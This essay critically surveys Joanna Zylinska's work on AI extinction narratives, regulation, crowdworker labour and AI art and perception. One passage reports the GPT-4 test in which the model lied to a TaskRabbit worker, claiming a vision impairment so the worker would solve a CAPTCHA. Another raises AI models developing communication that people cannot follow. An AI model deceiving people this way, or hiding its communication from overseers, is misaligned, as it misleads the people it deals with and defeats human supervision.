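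She is right about the timing, and Tegmark's figure of fifty years seems complacent. But the meeting shows only what one new organisation chose to work on, and people who want to make a subject mainstream presumably think too few others are working on it. To show that this work displaced work on the climate, Zylinska would have to identify people or money that would otherwise have gone to the climate. She also uses the meeting to support a claim about "the majority of investors", most of whom had nothing to do with it. The people who pay for faster AI development are often not the people who warn against it, so the charge might be true of only one group.

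A related and more common claim is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Zylinska also comes close to making this claim. Burlington Contemporary's reviewer noticed that her Anthropocene imperative first refers to climate change and later includes other social dangers, such as the loss of privacy at home.

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines with their opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi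 had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups. Across the experiments, participants rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses, and it did not recur in June.

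So a few headlines don't seem to make people forget about bias or lost jobs. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich news release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The participants saw five headlines and answered a survey, which doesn't show how years of news coverage would affect them or how institutions award grants, choose research topics or draft laws. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between what individuals worry about and what institutions fund and regulate. Zylinska's claim is that researchers and investors neglect the climate, so these results have little bearing on it.

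The evidence about institutions is patchier. Swoboda and colleagues point to California, where the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, and to steady funding for AI ethics organisations. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute. The group accepts that some trade-offs are possible, since a regulator worried about present harms might work on removing bias from training data, which may do nothing to prevent extinction. On the other side, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, observe that extinction warnings have already reached policymakers, and mention a speech to the European Parliament that echoed one. The speech is a sign of influence, but not evidence of what the warning displaced. None of these researchers tracked money and careers into and out of climate work, which a proper test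 of Zylinska's version would require.

### Regulation and company warnings

Zylinska's most practical claim is that corporate AI ethics often serves as "a rhetorical and legal smokescreen". Companies, she writes, hire moral philosophers and advertise their values while trying to get around national laws. She prefers "that old-school mode of intervention, regulation". In *After AI Art* she again called AI ethics a stop-gap and asked for "ethics, full stop". In *Diffused Seeing*, Zylinska (2024) also mentioned "present-day feeble calls for AI regulation", which reads as a complaint about the weakness of the calls more than about regulation.

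By 2026 the calls to restrain AI were stronger, and some came from AI companies. *It's the End of the World as We Know It*, an unsigned newsletter from Open Humanities Press (Open Humanities, 2026), lists several. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development. His co-founder Jack Clark said that a mandatory "kill switch" might become necessary, and OpenAI urged the British government to legislate on the most powerful models. Risk researchers went further. The essay for Imagining the Digital Future called for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger, who had helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, argued to Mattila that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

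The newsletter's writer suspects that AI companies use talk of extinction as advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for the stock market, and the writer argues that a technology that could kill everyone sounds powerful enough to invest in. The writer takes this argument from the novelist Cory Doctorow and suggests asking, "Who benefits from persuading us that it might?" The newsletter has no named author, and there is no reason to read it as Zylinska's view, although Open Humanities Press also published her *AI Art*. Zylinska makes her own version of the argument in *Diffused Seeing*, where she says that AI engineers and their backers mix promises with "veiled threats" about machines surpassing humans, which lets them play both Dr Frankenstein and humanity's saviour.

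A warning can be true even if a company gains from it. Commercial motives also do little to explain a proposal to ban the companies' next products. Swoboda and colleagues add that frightening people is a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened politicians are likely to regulate more.

The suspicion is more useful when it concerns the content of the rules. The newsletter also summarises Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which argues that the leading companies wanted regulators to concentrate on dangerous "frontier" models because this drew attention away from the models already in use. Readers can check a claim like that by looking at which systems a draft law covers. Zylinska prefers regulation to ethics but doesn't go into such detail, and a company can help to write a law as well as a code of ethics.

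Her other remedy is better stories, and she wants artists to imagine better ways of living with AI. She admires Asimov for doing ethics in fiction, whatever she thinks of his laws. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books have "wonderful stories" in them, which makes the risks they describe easy to discuss but doesn't make those risks the greatest ones. Extinction stories may also work poorly as campaigning. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these stories have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This supports Zylinska's call for other stories, but it also suggests that extinction stories influence the public less than their critics fear.

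### Concessions and changes since 2020

Zylinska borrows a joke from the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who said in 2015 that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. She takes it as a call for restraint in language, but writes that the present lack of worry doesn't rule out that intelligent machines will one day endanger humanity. She also allows that AI's intelligence may be superior to human intelligence and unrecognisable to people, and notes that people have already failed to recognise intelligence in octopuses.

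Zylinska doesn't pursue the consequences of the second admission. If people can't recognise something, they can't supervise it. She told Pacovsky that some AI models might bypass human understanding and develop a form of communication that makes sense to the models themselves. She finds this possibility interesting, but anyone responsible for controlling such models would find it alarming.

Some of what she wrote in 2020 is now out of date. She described the new AI as "first and foremost a sophisticated agent of pattern recognition", and discussion of its threats to humanity as "mainly speculation at this point". Citing Tegmark, she added that no one seriously believed "proper AI" would come any time soon. In March 2025 the evaluator METR reported that the length of tasks AI models could complete about half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had been doubling roughly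 every seven months since 2019. The tasks were mostly in software, and models have since taken on much longer ones. "Pattern recognition" may still describe how these models learn, but it no longer indicates what they cannot do.

OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4 describes a test by the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation. The model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said no and claimed to have a vision impairment. Extinction is still a forecast, and a long way from this, but discussion of the threat no longer rests only on speculation, because people have now seen a machine deceive a stranger.

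Zylinska has changed her emphasis on what machines can do. In *Diffused Seeing* she argues against dismissing generative AI as mere mimicry and asks whether it might have a nonhuman form of understanding. She seems to have written about extinction by AI only in passing since 2023. In *After AI Art* she lists the survival of the species among public anxieties about AI, alongside lost income, and says that people's task of "rising to AI" may need to become an uprising. *Bio-AI* (Zylinska, 2025) treats AI as a "relational technology of life" and is concerned with large-scale media art. In her conversation with Pacovsky, she named nuclear war and the climate as the crises that call for more humility about being human.

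## What Zylinska's artworks and image studies show about AI, labour and perception

Zylinska asks artists for better stories about technology and also makes films and photographs, and she explains why in the coda to *The End of Man*. She takes from Mirzoeff the idea that people can't see the Anthropocene, because it stretches over centuries, and can only make pictures of it. The usual pictures show a polar bear on melting ice or an oil spill from the air. She thinks these calm people because they hide the possibility that one day there will be nothing to see and nobody to see it. People also breathe the Anthropocene in polluted air, so she wants art that engages more than sight.

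In her 2020 artist's statement *Postcards from the End of the World*, Zylinska makes a similar complaint about "ruin porn", pictures of abandoned buildings and dying civilisations that let viewers enjoy having survived. Both complaints are about what viewers feel, but she offers no evidence from viewers. A picture of an oil spill could just as easily make someone angry.

*Exit Man* (2017), the film that accompanies *The End of Man*, consists mostly of Zylinska's own still photographs, with some archive images. The photographs come from what she calls a "local museum of the Anthropocene", which she had been building for several years. The voiceover reworks the book's main themes, so the film changes the tone of the argument more than its content. Zylinska told Milani that she meant it to interrupt the heroic tone of apocalypse stories, with their demand for revelation and redemption. Her latest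 film, */collapse* (2026), draws on a Reddit forum of the same name. She says that it explores the forum's mood of "sober resignation" and deliberately leaves the story unresolved.

### The workers behind the machine

*View from the Window* (2018) is more specifically about the people whose labour AI depends on. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace, crowdworkers do small tasks, such as tagging photographs or filling in surveys, for a small payment each. Amazon named it after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human chess master hidden inside. The company has informally called the service "artificial artificial intelligence", because people do jobs on it that would cost too much to program.

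In *AI Art*, Zylinska connects these workers with ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that became the leading training set for computer vision. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues could gather pictures from the internet but could not label so many themselves, so they hired about 50,000 crowdworkers. Zylinska dates this inconsistently, writing that Li's team launched ImageNet in 2009 with 10,000 images in twenty classes, but hired the workers who made it large in 2007. When Jia Deng, Li and their colleagues introduced ImageNet in a 2009 paper, it already had 3.2 million images in more than 5,000 categories, which they had checked using Mechanical Turk. The mistake doesn't affect her main point that computers learned to recognise objects from the work of thousands of people whose names few users of the technology know.

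For her own project, Zylinska hired 100 crowdworkers to each take one photograph of the view from a window. Anyone in a room without a window had to go to the next room that had one. She told them the task was for a research and art project on human and machine creativity. They could not send stock photos or old pictures, and she asked them to make the photograph beautiful, however they understood beauty. She expected the task to take one or two minutes and says she paid double the US living wage. Workers accepted the tasks almost immediately.

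The whole job paid $35, or 35 cents a photograph. That comes to $21 an hour for someone who needed one minute and $10.50 for someone who needed two. Only people who finished in under a minute and a half earned double the federal minimum wage of $7.25, and estimates of a living wage are usually higher than that minimum.

Zylinska's pay was still good for Mechanical Turk. She quotes an article in *The Atlantic* about a study, led by Kotaro Hara, of 3.8 million tasks done by 2,676 workers on the platform. The workers earned a median of about $2 an hour, and only 4 per cent earned more than $7.25. Hara said that workers lose a lot of time looking for tasks, waiting for pages to load and giving up on badly explained jobs. Zylinska's hourly rate doesn't include this time. A worker who spent ten minutes searching and one minute taking the photograph for her would also have earned about $2 an hour.

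She presented the results in pairs, as an automated photobook. Some views look like American suburbs, and others might be from India or Latin America. She could only guess from the signs, buildings and plants, because the platform identifies its workers by number. The title refers to what people often call the first photograph, which Joseph Nicéphore Niépce took from his window in the 1820s. His exposure lasted eight hours, so sunlight falls on both sides of the buildings, a scene no human eye could have seen. In the crowdworkers' pictures, a window frame, curtain or mosquito net sometimes shows that somebody is standing in a room, looking out.

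The photographs make it hard to ignore that people do the work behind a service customers use like software. But a view of a street doesn't show how long the photographer works, what else they live on or why they took the job. The 100 people who took this unusually well-paid task also can't represent the whole workforce, and Zylinska calls the collection "non-comprehensive". She also claims that the artwork "returns agency and pleasure to the workers", which only the workers could confirm.

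Other artists came closer to asking crowdworkers about their work. Andy Baio had them photograph themselves holding signs that gave their reasons for doing it. Nick Thurston hired them to write poems for his book *Of the Subcontract*, and one responded to the fee with the line "Would you do work for this measly amount?"

Zylinska admits that her use of Mechanical Turk was "not unproblematic", since it could help perpetuate unfair working conditions by validating Amazon's platform. She finds a partial defence in the art historian Claire Bishop's idea of "delegated performance", in which artists hire people to perform their own place in society. Bishop thinks critics should treat such works as art about labour and not only as small cases of exploitation. Her argument helps explain why the work is worth looking at, but does not settle whether Zylinska should have hired people on those terms.

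Trevor Paglen's *From 'Apple' to 'Anomaly'* covered a curved wall at London's Barbican Centre with about 30,000 photographs from ImageNet. Zylinska thought the work failed to expose the bias in such databases, as its wall text promised it would, but did alert visitors to a change in how the world is seen. Her verdict also fits her own *View from the Window*, which is better as an alert than as an investigation. Readers will learn more about crowdworkers' conditions from Hara's figures.

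### Why "Can computers be creative?" is the wrong question

Most of *AI Art* is about art that people make with AI. Zylinska says it is misguided to ask, as people usually do, whether computers can be creative, because this compares computers with a self-contained human, and she doesn't believe humans are self-contained.

Zylinska takes her alternative from Vilém Flusser, a Czech-born philosopher who wrote about photography. He used "apparatus" to mean a machine, its software and the wider system that supports them. A camera's programme allows a vast but limited range of pictures, from which the photographer selects. The photographer uses the camera to carry out an intention, but what the camera can do also shapes that intention. Flusser called this "programmed freedom". Zylinska extends the idea to human life in general, because genes and tools also limit what people can do without dictating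 it. She therefore prefers to ask in what way humans can be creative.

Zylinska uses *The Next Rembrandt* (2016) as an example of how little AI art can achieve. Microsoft and its partners used software to analyse more than 300 scans of Rembrandt's works and identify their most characteristic features. The software combined these into a new portrait of a bearded white man in a hat and white collar, and a 3D printer built up the ink to look like oil paint. Zylinska contrasts this with Aristotle's view of art as imitation, in which the artist adds something to nature. She calls style transfer, the copying of an established artist's manner, "pure mimicry". People enjoy guessing whether such a picture could fool an expert, but they learn nothing new about the world from it.

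If everybody works within a programme, it is not obvious why a computer that recombines Rembrandt's habits should count for less than a pupil who does the same. Zylinska's best answer is that she holds both to the same standard. She values art that finds new forms of expression or intervenes in the world, and a human copyist would fail that test too. But this is a standard for judging works, so it leaves open whether a computer could one day meet it.

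She is harsher about the artists who were then making dreamlike faces with generative adversarial networks, pairs of programs in which one produces images and the other evaluates them, so that both improve. She calls much of this art "a glorified version of Candy Crush". Politically, she objects that it advertises the technology companies that often support it. Mike Tyka, for example, was a Google scientist, and Mario Klingemann had been an artist in residence at Google's online arts platform.

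Zylinska prefers Lauren McCarthy, who acted as a human version of Amazon's Alexa by installing cameras, microphones and switches in volunteers' homes, watching the volunteers and turning on their lights. People who hardly notice a listening device find it strange when a person does the same job. McCarthy's work uses less AI than Klingemann's, but people can learn more from it about living with AI.

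### The perception machine

In *The Perception Machine*, Zylinska (2023) shifts her focus from making pictures to seeing. The title refers to the bodies that perceive, the cameras and software that record and sort images, and the society that uses them. She wants to study these together because images now have practical effects as well as meanings. For example, a passport gate can recognise a face and open without any person having looked at the picture.

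She adapted the title from *The Vision Machine*, in which the French theorist Paul Virilio treated the automation of sight mainly as a loss. Zylinska shares his concern about surveillance and war, but she doesn't mourn a natural way of seeing, because she thinks human vision has always depended on technology.

Her chapter on machine vision goes back to an experiment that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published in 1959. They lightly anaesthetised cats, immobilised their eyes with a drug, and showed them dots and other shapes of light, which had little effect. Then some cells in the visual part of the brain began firing rapidly, and Hubel and Wiesel eventually realised that the cells were responding to the edge of the slide, where light met dark. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr described vision as information processing that begins with simple features such as edges and ends with three-dimensional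 objects. Computer scientists built on both the 1959 finding and Marr's theory.

Zylinska objects that this model is based on animals that could not move. Animals normally see while they act in a particular place, and what they see depends on their history with it. This is a fair criticism of a theory of sight, but it matters less to an engineer whose system has to find faulty parts on a conveyor belt, because the system can do that without seeing as a cat does.

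In response she sets out to design, on paper, a "nontrivial perception machine". The cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster called a machine trivial if the same input always gives the same output. A nontrivial machine's output also depends on what has happened to it before. Zylinska adds that the machine must be antiracist and must oppose imperialism, because the practice of sorting the world through photographs comes from colonial rule. She has good historical reasons for this requirement, but it doesn't follow from von Foerster's distinction, because a machine whose past affects its output could serve any politics.

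Zylinska's example is *The Recognition Machine* (2018), by Antje Van Wichelen and the group SICV, which she tried at a festival in Cologne. It looks like a photo booth. An ordinary software classifier assigns the visitor's face one of seven labels, such as anger, fear or neutral, and the machine then prints the portrait with a nineteenth-century photograph that colonial-era researchers took to measure and classify people. The classifier sometimes gets the emotion wrong. Zylinska values those errors because they remind visitors that similar mistakes can do harm outside a gallery. Any change in perception happens in visitors, who learn something about the history of sorting people by their faces.

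In the next chapter, Zylinska uses AI image-generating networks to rework Chris Marker's *La Jetée* (1962). Marker's film consists almost entirely of still photographs and follows a man whom scientists send through time after a nuclear war. She describes her own film, *A Gift of the World (Oedipus on the Jetty)* (2021), as a gender-fluid version of her feminist counterapocalypse. She calls this practice AUTO-FOTO-KINO because it combines automation, photography and cinema. Phones already take photographs at the speed of video, and Zylinska argues that on a long enough timescale every image moves. She hopes the practice can give people some freedom within a system of automated images. Her own freedom was of the limited kind Flusser describes, because she chose from pictures that somebody else's software made possible.

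Zylinska says the book is about "photographing ourselves a better future", for humans and nonhumans. Her most practical attempt is *Feminist with a Drone* (2021), for which she flew a cheap toy drone over south-west London. It failed on almost every take-off, and its low-resolution camera recorded crooked horizons instead of the usual commanding view from above. She calls the results "loser images". In the interview with Milani, Zylinska connects such work with Tsing's "good-enough" worlds, which don't require anyone to know the future.

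Labad (2024), in *On How to Hack the Perception Machine (After Photography)*, likes the drone project and the book's other case studies, but finds that Zylinska does not deliver the "philosophy of after-photography" she promises. Labad is more persuaded by Zylinska's claim that predictions help make the future. The book gives the example of Hewlett-Packard, which scored its employees on how likely they were to leave. Labad thinks such a score would probably change how the company treated people, which might then lead them to leave. She concludes that a future somebody photographs "may eventually happen".

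The Hewlett-Packard example doesn't support that much hope. The company's prediction could affect employees because managers had the power to act on it. Nobody with comparable power is ready to act on a crooked picture of London. Loser images may change how some viewers think about drones, but they can't change how anyone uses drones without support from people in politics or business.

### A kinder view of AI art

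In 2020, Zylinska described the work of Klingemann and others as partly "screensaver art". In her 2025 article on bio-AI, she reported that critics dismiss large AI installations as screensavers, and said these works deserve "a more rounded critical response".

Zylinska discusses Refik Anadol, who fills gallery walls with flowing, flower-like images that AI generates from records of rainforest plants, fungi and animals. Visitors often fall into a half-meditative state and move with the pixels. Zylinska compares them with the first cinema audiences, who felt the movement on the screen in their own bodies. She calls the effect "data animism", since animism means treating things as alive or sentient. She thinks people who feel that the images are alive also feel more alive themselves, and that sharing this feeling in a room might lead some of them, though "very few", to think about what they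 owe to other living things. She bases her account on watching and interpreting audiences, so whether the images have this effect is untested.

Zylinska's praise for Anna Ridler is less of a change of mind, because she was already asking for art like Ridler's in 2020. Ridler took 10,000 photographs of tulips and spent a year creating a model from them. She labelled every photograph herself, a job companies usually pass to crowdworkers. Her subject also includes the money behind the technology. The price of Bitcoin controls the stripes on the tulips the model generates, which links the excitement about AI and cryptocurrency with the Dutch tulip craze of the seventeenth century.

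Anadol's work is the real test of Zylinska's change of view, because it has the scale and prettiness she used to mock. She still objects to its energy use and compares the reasoning behind one project to carbon offsetting by technology companies. She also still worries about the labour of labelling data and about art that serves as corporate publicity. But she now thinks the audience's pleasure may start them thinking, whereas in 2020 she thought it sent them to sleep. In a note, she calls her earlier criticism "unsparing" and says she now looks for possibilities, however minor, inside a system that nobody can stand outside.

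Her own practice changed less than her criticism did. She ends the article with *Les Fleurs du métal* (2024), a music video remake of Baudelaire's poems *Les Fleurs du mal* that she made with several AI models. But she had already used a generative adversarial network in 2020 to make *Neuromatic*, a video of shifting medical pictures of eyes and brains. That same year, in *AI Art*, she ridiculed other artists' experiments with the same technique.
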